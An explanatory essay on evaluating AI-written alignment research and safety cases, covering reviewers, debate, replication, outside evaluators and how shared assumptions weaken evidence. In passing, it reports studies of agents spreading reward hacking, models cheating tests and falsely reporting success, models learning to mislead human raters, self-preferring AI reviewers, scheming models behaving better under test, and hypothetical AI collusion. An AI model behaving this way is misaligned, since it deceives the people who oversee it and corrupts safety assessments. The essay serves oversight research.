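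Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. So a checker who trusts a report because it seems too detailed to be false is assuming that its author couldn't have invented the details, even if the checker has looked only at the report.

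*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that alignment research involves many hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Research agents could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to sabotage the work.

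Leike now accepts that hard fuzzy tasks are a serious difficulty. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he joined Anthropic, he reports that his team spent much of 2025 on them without much progress. But he is more optimistic about alignment than ever, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas. He also thinks people will still be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher. He has moved from a general claim about evaluation towards finding parts of the work that people can measure.

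### Human experts

Experts can question an experiment's purpose as well as its execution, but they miss many errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into a paper and gave it to a medical journal's reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.6, and training made little difference. Alignment researchers may be better or worse at this than medical reviewers, but a company should not assume that an expert who has read a paper has found its main faults.

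Reviewers' time is the other limit. If each paper gets four reviews, which take 12 hours in total by Leike's figure, a company whose agents write 100 papers a week would need 1,200 hours of reviewing a week, or about 30 people working full time. Most companies will have to use software for the first reading and have people examine a selection.

Software can help people check the work. Leike cites an experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they found alone. But people may rely too much on automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures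 were 80 and 20 percent.

As a precaution, experts can write down their own verdict before they see the AI's, then use the AI's list of faults to recheck the work. If the company records both verdicts, it can find out whether the AI's advice improves its experts' decisions or mostly replaces them.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every paper, log and line of code, and it costs far less than a human reviewer. Its usefulness depends heavily on what it is given. Luo and colleagues found that without the logs and code, their auditor did little better than guessing.

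A reviewer may also detect a fault and fail to act on it. *BadScientist* (Jiang et al., 2025) had an AI agent write unsound papers with fabricated results and submitted them to AI reviewers. The reviewers often raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. Those models are now old, but the company can easily avoid this failure with any model by deciding in advance that some faults, such as a reported result that didn't come from an actual run, are enough to reject a paper whatever its overall score.

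AI reviewers may also favor their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng asked models to compare summaries of news articles. The better a model was at recognizing its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and training a model to recognize them better increased the preference. In Epoch AI's November 2026 trial, models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that the problem persists.

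Blind review may not prevent this. Using a reviewer from a different model family helps, and so does asking about specific faults instead of overall quality. "Did the agent exclude any jobs after seeing their scores?" leaves less room for a preference about style than "Is this a good paper?"

Models can also have very different standards, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues found when they had a second model grade the same papers. The company therefore learns little from a pass rate until it knows how strict its reviewer is.

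### Adding a second model

Two reviewers help most when they miss different faults. Suppose each misses a fraction m of serious faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they miss faults independently and 1 means that they always miss the same ones. The fraction that both miss is

both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults and their misses are independent, only 4 percent of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 12 percent do. In that case, a weaker second reviewer whose misses are independent of the first one's would be a better choice. Even if the weaker reviewer misses 40 percent of faults, only 8 percent get past both.

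Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If there are four options and the wrong ones are equally tempting, they would agree 33 percent of the time by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a reviewer from another company is still a sensible precaution, but it does not make the reviewer independent.

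A reader commenting on Leike's 2026 post explains why this could matter more for AI research than for human research. People trust science partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. If one model does most of the research, its errors in judgement may go uncorrected. A company also cannot simply send the difficult judgements to a person, because the model makes dozens of small ones in every project, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention.

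Models can share errors without cooperating, but Yudkowsky also raised the possibility that sufficiently advanced AIs would cooperate deliberately, with one approving another's dangerous design in return for a share of the benefits. He specified that this would require more than human-level intelligence, so it doesn't describe today's reviewers well, but it would defeat any system that relied only on AIs checking each other.

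Current agents can pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Seeing the cheat rejected did little to deter them, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

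These agents were doing tasks rather than reviewing papers, so the percentages may not apply to reviewers. But if ten agents share a workspace and all approve the same shortcut, the company should not count that as ten independent approvals. It should keep reviewers apart until each has submitted a verdict, and start them without the memory or notes of the agents that did the work. It matters most to separate reviewers from the researcher agents, who may still need to share results with each other because that can speed up a search.

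### Debate between AIs

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a way for a judge to evaluate claims the judge could not check alone. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and try to expose the faults in each other's case, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one, because a capable opponent can point to exactly where it fails.

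For example, one model might argue that the new reward reduced false reports, and another that it taught the assistant to phrase false reports vaguely. The second model can quote five vague reports that the grader passed, and the first has to explain them, so the judge does not have to read 1,000 reports.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about stories they could not read, while the debaters could read and quote from them. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

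The results are less clear when the judge lacks skill rather than information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate generally beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but the results of this comparison were mixed on other tasks.

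Alignment research often requires skill that the judge does not have. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however many AI debates they heard. A long argument might also contain one bad step that neither debater can find. Leike reported that his team made little progress on fuzzy tasks, but he was describing all of scalable oversight, the research area that uses AI to help people evaluate AI, rather than debate alone. His team's best guess was that the tasks they had reliable answers for did not benefit from reasoning, so this limited progress doesn't show that debate cannot work. For now, debate is most useful where a debater can end the argument by pointing to something the judge can verify, such as a line of code or a log entry.

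### Replication and outside evaluators

Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This protects well against luck, but not against a fault that every replication shares, such as the testing software's false "passed" messages.

A more independent replication starts from a description of the method rather than the agent's code. Another team writes its own code, collects new jobs and chooses its own grading method. If it gets a similar result, a bug or an oddity in the original data is an unlikely explanation. If it doesn't, the two teams have to find out which difference between the experiments was responsible, and they may discover that the description left out something essential. A company should reserve this kind of replication for results that will affect a decision, because it costs almost as much as the original experiment.

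A company's own staff may also want the result to be true, particularly if a release depends on it. An outside evaluator has less reason to want that, but needs enough access to check the claims and enough freedom to publish what it finds. Two AI companies agreed new terms in late 2026.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact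 confidential information and ask for delays.

Redactions can matter a lot even when the company has no veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see. An agreed scope has a similar effect, because an evaluator can report only on what it could examine. A useful report therefore states what the evaluator asked for and did not get, and whether the redactions affect its conclusion.

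Outside evaluators may also make the same errors as the company. If they use the same AI model to read the logs, or accept the company's benchmarks, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Matching the checker to the claim

No single checker suits every claim, so it makes sense to choose one that is strong where a mistake is most likely.

| Claim | Suitable checker | What it could still miss |
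|---|---|---|
| A theorem follows from its assumptions | Proof-checking software, with an expert to read the formal statement | Assumptions that are false of the real system |
| A method improves a score | A separate team with new data | A score that measures the wrong thing |
| A paper matches the work behind it | An AI reviewer with the logs and code, with a person to follow up its warnings | Faults that nobody told the reviewer to look for |
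| A particular cause explains a model's behaviour | Someone other than the proposer, who designs an experiment to refute the explanation | Causes that nobody has suggested |
| A new threat is unlikely, or a strategy will work | Experts from different schools of thought who give their reasons separately | An assumption that they all share |
| A company's evidence supports a release | An outside evaluator with access to internal data | Anything outside its access or scope |

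Experts are a weak check on the claim about a new threat, but there may be no better one. The company should give more weight to their specific objections than to how many of them approve. If one expert finds a way for the strategy to fail, the others can examine it, and they can often recognize a good objection that none of them would have thought of.

### Testing the checkers first

A company can measure how good a checker is by using cases with known answers. Leike recommends deliberately making some answers better or worse and seeing whether evaluators notice. The company can also learn which help makes evaluators faster or more accurate by changing only the help they receive and keeping the evaluators and the model the same.

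Carlsmith suggests several tests for harder subjects. Physicists who don't know string theory could use an AI to try to reproduce recent results that the AI did not see in training. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them and test whether AI help lets those people catch them. To test forecasts, they could use events that happened after a model's training ended.

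For the coding assistant, the company could collect 100 research reports that it has already checked thoroughly and plant one serious fault in each of 50. A checker that finds 40 of the 50 faults has a detection rate of 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The company can use the other 50 reports to measure how often the checker flags a serious fault that isn't there.

The same trial shows how much a second checker would add. If two checkers each miss ten of the 50 faults and their misses are independent, about two faults should get past both. If six get past both, the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and the pair will let through 12 percent of such faults instead of 4.

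People and several different models should write the planted faults, because a reviewing model that writes its own will plant only faults it can come up with, and it will probably be good at finding those. The set should also include real mistakes from the company's past projects. The checkers must not know which reports are part of the trial, since they may read more carefully during a test. The company should repeat the trial whenever it changes the reviewing model or the model that does the research, because a reviewer that catches an old model's errors may miss a new model's.

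## Judging a safety argument and adding up its evidence

After suitable checkers have approved every result, a company still has to decide whether the results together show that its model is safe enough to release. Other industries use a safety case for this kind of decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), safety-critical industries have relied on such arguments for over fifty years. AI companies now publish similar documents about their models, sometimes called risk reports.

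### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller ones, until each is small enough to support with evidence such as a test result. Each level includes an argument for why the smaller claims, if true, establish the larger one.

Suppose a bank will give the coding assistant 100,000 jobs a year, and the company claims that no more than one false report will get through every ten years on average. It supports this with two smaller claims:

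- The assistant makes a false report on at most 1 job in 10,000. The evidence is a test of 30,000 jobs with no false reports.
- The program that blocks unsupported reports stops at least 99 percent of false ones. The evidence is a trial in which it stopped all of 300 planted false reports.

Each test supports its claim with about 95 percent confidence. In the argument, multiplying the figures gives 0.1 false reports a year (100,000 jobs × 1/10,000 × 1/100).

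This assumes the program stops real false reports as often as it stopped the planted ones. If nearly all the real ones occur because the testing software wrongly displays "passed" after a timeout, the program will let them through. The bank could then receive ten false reports a year, a hundred times as many as the company claimed, even though both tests were accurate.

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a step in the argument a defeater. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), distinguish defeaters by what they attack:

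- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as three false reports in the bank's first 5,000 jobs.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the agent may have used some of the 30,000 test jobs to tune the reward.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim could be false even though the evidence is sound. The timeouts are an example.

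A reviewer who only checks the evidence will miss undercutting defeaters. The reviewer can look for them by asking of each step, "If all of this evidence is correct, how could the claim still be false?" Removing every known defeater makes the case stronger, but there may be others nobody has thought of.

### What an AI can write or review

An AI can do much of the clerical work, such as drafting a list of hazards, linking each claim to its evidence, and finding every claim that depends on a changed test result. This is useful because these documents often run to several hundred pages, as *LLMs as Judges* points out.

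*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a paper on medical devices, cites attempts to use language models to analyze hazards, write a safety case for Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, and find defeaters. Several of these studies used GPT-4 Turbo, so they provide little evidence about what current models can do.

*LLMs as Judges* turns established review criteria into formal rules and builds a model's reviewing instructions from them. These rules work well for finding structural faults, such as a claim with no evidence under it. The bank's safety case would pass a check for unsupported claims, since both of its smaller claims have evidence. To find the timeouts, a reviewer would need to know how the testing software behaves, which the document's structure doesn't show.

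A company that asks an agent to write a safety case can also bias the result, because the request tells the agent which conclusion to reach. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, an instruction to look for support changed Claude Code's conclusions far more than its estimates.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised the same problem about human authors in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to look for evidence that supports what they set out to show, and to interpret unclear evidence in its favor. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will therefore tend to conclude that it is.

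In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. An AI company could easily make the same assumption about a new model because its earlier models caused no disaster.

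Leveson recommends that safety analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. But someone looking for faults in a complicated system will always find some, so the company needs to decide in advance which faults would stop a release. Someone other than the author then has to rule on each fault the analysts find.

AI makes it fairly easy to challenge a safety case, because one agent can write the case while a model from another developer looks for defeaters. This avoids the worry human reviewers may have about offending a colleague. The company can plant flaws in old safety cases and measure how many the second model finds, as it would for any other checker.

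### An outside review of a real safety argument

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from AI automating research as low. The commentary adds that the company's best task-based tests of AI's ability to automate research had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

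Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's own research. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

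METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

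The criticism is sound. Suppose the estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, and errors in either direction are equally likely. Then there is a 46 percent chance that the true factor is above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but "not yet" still conveys much more certainty than the evidence supported.

METR agreed with the conclusion about risk but disputed a step in the argument for it. Reviewers need to report their judgments of the conclusion and the argument separately, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and a company whose bad argument goes unchallenged may use it again when the conclusion is false. In its review of the same section of Anthropic's February report, METR had judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR also wrote an updated review that anticipated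 changes to the report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly.

How much a reviewer can find depends on their access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

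METR's own estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, needs the same scrutiny. Brinsa reports that the main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

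METR also relied on the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. However, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation for the estimate. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

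### When AI agents produce the evidence

People wrote most of the arguments discussed so far. Bowkis and colleagues consider what happens if AI agents take over more and more of the research and eventually write the safety argument too.

They imagine a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N and human researchers work on aligning agent N+1, then produce an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys agent N+1, which helps to assess agent N+2. Errors can accumulate. If each approval has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, ten approvals have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one mistake.

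Bowkis and colleagues consider only honest mistakes, though an AI author that deliberately sabotaged the work would make matters worse.

Bowkis and colleagues start by distinguishing fuzzy tasks from crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Nearly everyone can recognize a picture of a bus, for example, though few people could define exactly what makes it one. The problem is the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and Bowkis and colleagues think every safety assessment depends on some of them.

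One task in judging a safety argument is measuring the right thing. Researchers can't safely put a very capable model in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and models with planted faults. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about real use. Another task is combining evidence from studies whose uncertainties are related. A third is deciding which research to pursue, since unfunded research leaves a gap that the assessment may not mention.

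Even a task that looks crisp can contain fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build situations to test for them and interpret what the model does. Later, agents may also invent the measures of alignment. A flaw in a measure would affect all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that an assessment can fail either because individual studies contain errors that reviewers miss or because the agent combines sound studies wrongly.

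### Ten favorable studies

A numerical example illustrates the second kind of failure. Suppose ten studies of a model all come out favorable. Each had a probability of 0.9 of doing so if the model is safe and 0.3 if it isn't, so each multiplies the odds of safety by 3. If the studies are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Someone who started at even odds should now be 99.998 percent sure that the model is safe.

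Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption, for instance that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. There is a 10 percent chance that this is false, and in that case each study comes out favorable with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is safe. The probability of ten favorable results is then

- 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, if the model is safe
- 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0349, if it is unsafe.

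The ratio is about 10, so the probability of safety rises from 50 percent to only 91 percent. In general, with n favorable studies and a probability q that the shared assumption fails, the odds of safety increase by a factor of

1 / [q + (1 − q) / 3ⁿ]

| Favorable studies | Factor if independent | Probability of safety | Factor with the shared assumption | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
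| 1 | 3 | 75% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 3 | 27 | 96% | 7.5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.998% | 10.0 | 91% |

The factor can never exceed 1/q, which is 10 here, however many studies there are. An agent that writes a thousand more papers with the same assumption adds almost no evidence. A single study that doesn't depend on the assumption and also favors safety by 3 to 1 would raise the factor to 30 and the probability of safety to 97 percent.

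Testing the assumption can be more valuable still. If the company can reduce the chance that the assumption fails from 10 to 1 percent, the ten studies multiply the odds by nearly 100. The company could, for example, run all ten studies on a model it has deliberately made unsafe. If most of them come out unfavorable, they can evidently detect that kind of fault, though they may still miss one that arises naturally.

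The 10 percent may also be the wrong number to use, because the limit on the factor comes from the chance that the assumption fails when the model is unsafe. A model that is covertly pursuing a hidden objective has a reason to behave better in tests, so the assumption is more likely to fail for the models that the company most needs to detect. If the assumption has a 50 percent chance of failing for an unsafe model, ten favorable studies only double the odds of safety, and the probability of safety is 67 percent.

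Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example in which ten papers all assume the same theory of how models behave. They attribute shared uncertainty to agents that may have the same weights and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, and methods that many studies use. Some of these links are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, but others aren't.

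Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes drawing the connections as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which uncertain claims depend on which others. The diagram would help with the ten studies because it would show their shared assumption only once, with arrows to all ten, but it can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed.

A company might also ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, leaving fewer connections to consider, but it would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a small number of new studies that capture what the larger body of work found. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much the new studies had preserved. But if the original conclusions share an error,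 the new studies could repeat it.

### Why AI errors might be harder to find

Human researchers also make errors of judgement and combine evidence badly. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why these problems may be worse with AI, and the evidence for them varies.

The best-supported concern is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors people don't notice. Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After the models were trained this way, people working under a time limit approved their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. The models were small and the tasks short, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in alignment research.

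There is also good evidence that AI errors are correlated, since language models often give the same wrong answer. But nobody has compared AI and human research on the same alignment projects, so we don't know whether errors are more correlated in AI research. Human researchers' errors may be correlated too, because people in one small field read the same papers and often share an employer.

The volume of AI research is already a practical difficulty. Ten studies form 45 pairs that might share a fault, and a thousand form 499,500. A group of papers can also be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Reviewers with more to read will probably check each paper less carefully. But a company can limit how many studies it cites, and no experiment has shown that larger bodies of AI research lead to worse safety assessments.

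Some evidence suggests that agents make "alien" mistakes, unlike those people make. Luo and colleagues found that Agent Laboratory usually picked the first four datasets on a list, whatever they were, which is a plausible example. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Whether such mistakes are harder to find is conjecture. Reviewers may overlook a strange mistake because they don't think to check for it, but it may also stand out.

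The remaining reason is that safe designs for superintelligent systems may depend on arguments people cannot follow. This is a conjecture, and there is no example of it yet. Nobody can read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but proof-checking software such as Lean can check it. The worry is reasonable because no equivalent software can check a safety argument that rests on judgements about evidence.

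Bowkis and colleagues also cite evidence that current models mislead people when a task is too hard. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. They accept that many such errors are easy to catch now, but they worry that this will change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

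### Replies to the argument

Much of this also applies to human research, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. A company that keeps AI out of its alignment research still has to measure alignment indirectly and combine studies that share assumptions. A reader of *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a related note from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, objected that people also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal. AI research should therefore be compared with what people would produce in the same time. They might have produced far fewer studies and overlooked many of the same problems.

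Another reply, from Carlsmith, is that people have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science, which much alignment research resembles. Well-measured tasks avoid some of the problems because an agent gains nothing from a persuasive report when a separate program computes the score. People still have to make fuzzy judgements, but only for a few decisions, such as which benchmarks to use, and they can spend more time on those.

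Research by AI agents is also easier to check in some ways, because the agents can be tested more thoroughly than most human teams would accept. A company can run an agent on past projects with known answers and count how often its assessments were overconfident. It can ask fifty fresh copies to look for flaws in a safety case, or repeat an assessment with one assumption removed. The agents may still all miss an assumption they share.

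Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents to do fuzzy tasks well. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can grade, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But an agent that predicts a flawed honesty test perfectly has only learned about that test. The other is scalable oversight, which divides a hard question into easier ones. Some of these smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Existing methods also give little guidance on how to combine answers that are uncertain and related. A debate might establish that each of the ten studies is sound without examining the assumption they all rely on.

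They make a strong case that an assessment can be overconfident even when every study in it has passed review. How often this would happen is unknown, and it may be rare where direct measurements are available. Their pessimism seems right for claims about how a more capable model will behave in situations that nobody can safely test.

### When correction may come too late

Science usually recovers from errors of this kind. In the 19th century most physicists believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. The mistake lasted for decades but did little harm.

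*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* explains why alignment may be different. The most direct test of an idea is often the most dangerous. Giving a drug to patients is more informative than testing it in a dish, but a patient may die. A company that wants a model to make money can test it with a simulated trading account and then a real one. If the model loses money, the company can learn from the loss and try again. But the company would have to deploy a superintelligent system to test directly whether it is aligned, and if it isn't, there may be no second attempt.

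A reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly argued that developers can judge capabilities research by results such as revenue and can recover from a failure, whereas alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty.

The danger is smaller for the coding assistant. If its safety case is wrong, the bank will probably notice false reports, and the company can retrain the assistant. But this works only if the bank notices before serious damage occurs. Suppose the bank would notice the pattern after 50 false reports, and each report has an independent 2 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss. The chance of at least one such loss by then is about 64 percent.

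Another commenter on the note was more hopeful. AI progress has been rapid but continuous, and companies now release models more often, so the gaps between them are smaller. If each model differs only slightly from the last, errors in its safety case may show up as small incidents rather than a catastrophe. This is the best reason for optimism, and it supports releasing models in stages, starting where mistakes are easy to reverse.

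Even if models improve gradually, however, Bowkis and colleagues point out that evidence can fail all at once when a model gains a new ability. If one model cannot tell a test from real use and its successor can, all the studies that relied on this inability will become unreliable at once, even if the successor is only slightly better at everything else. The faster models improve, the less time a company has to learn from incidents with one model before it must judge the next.
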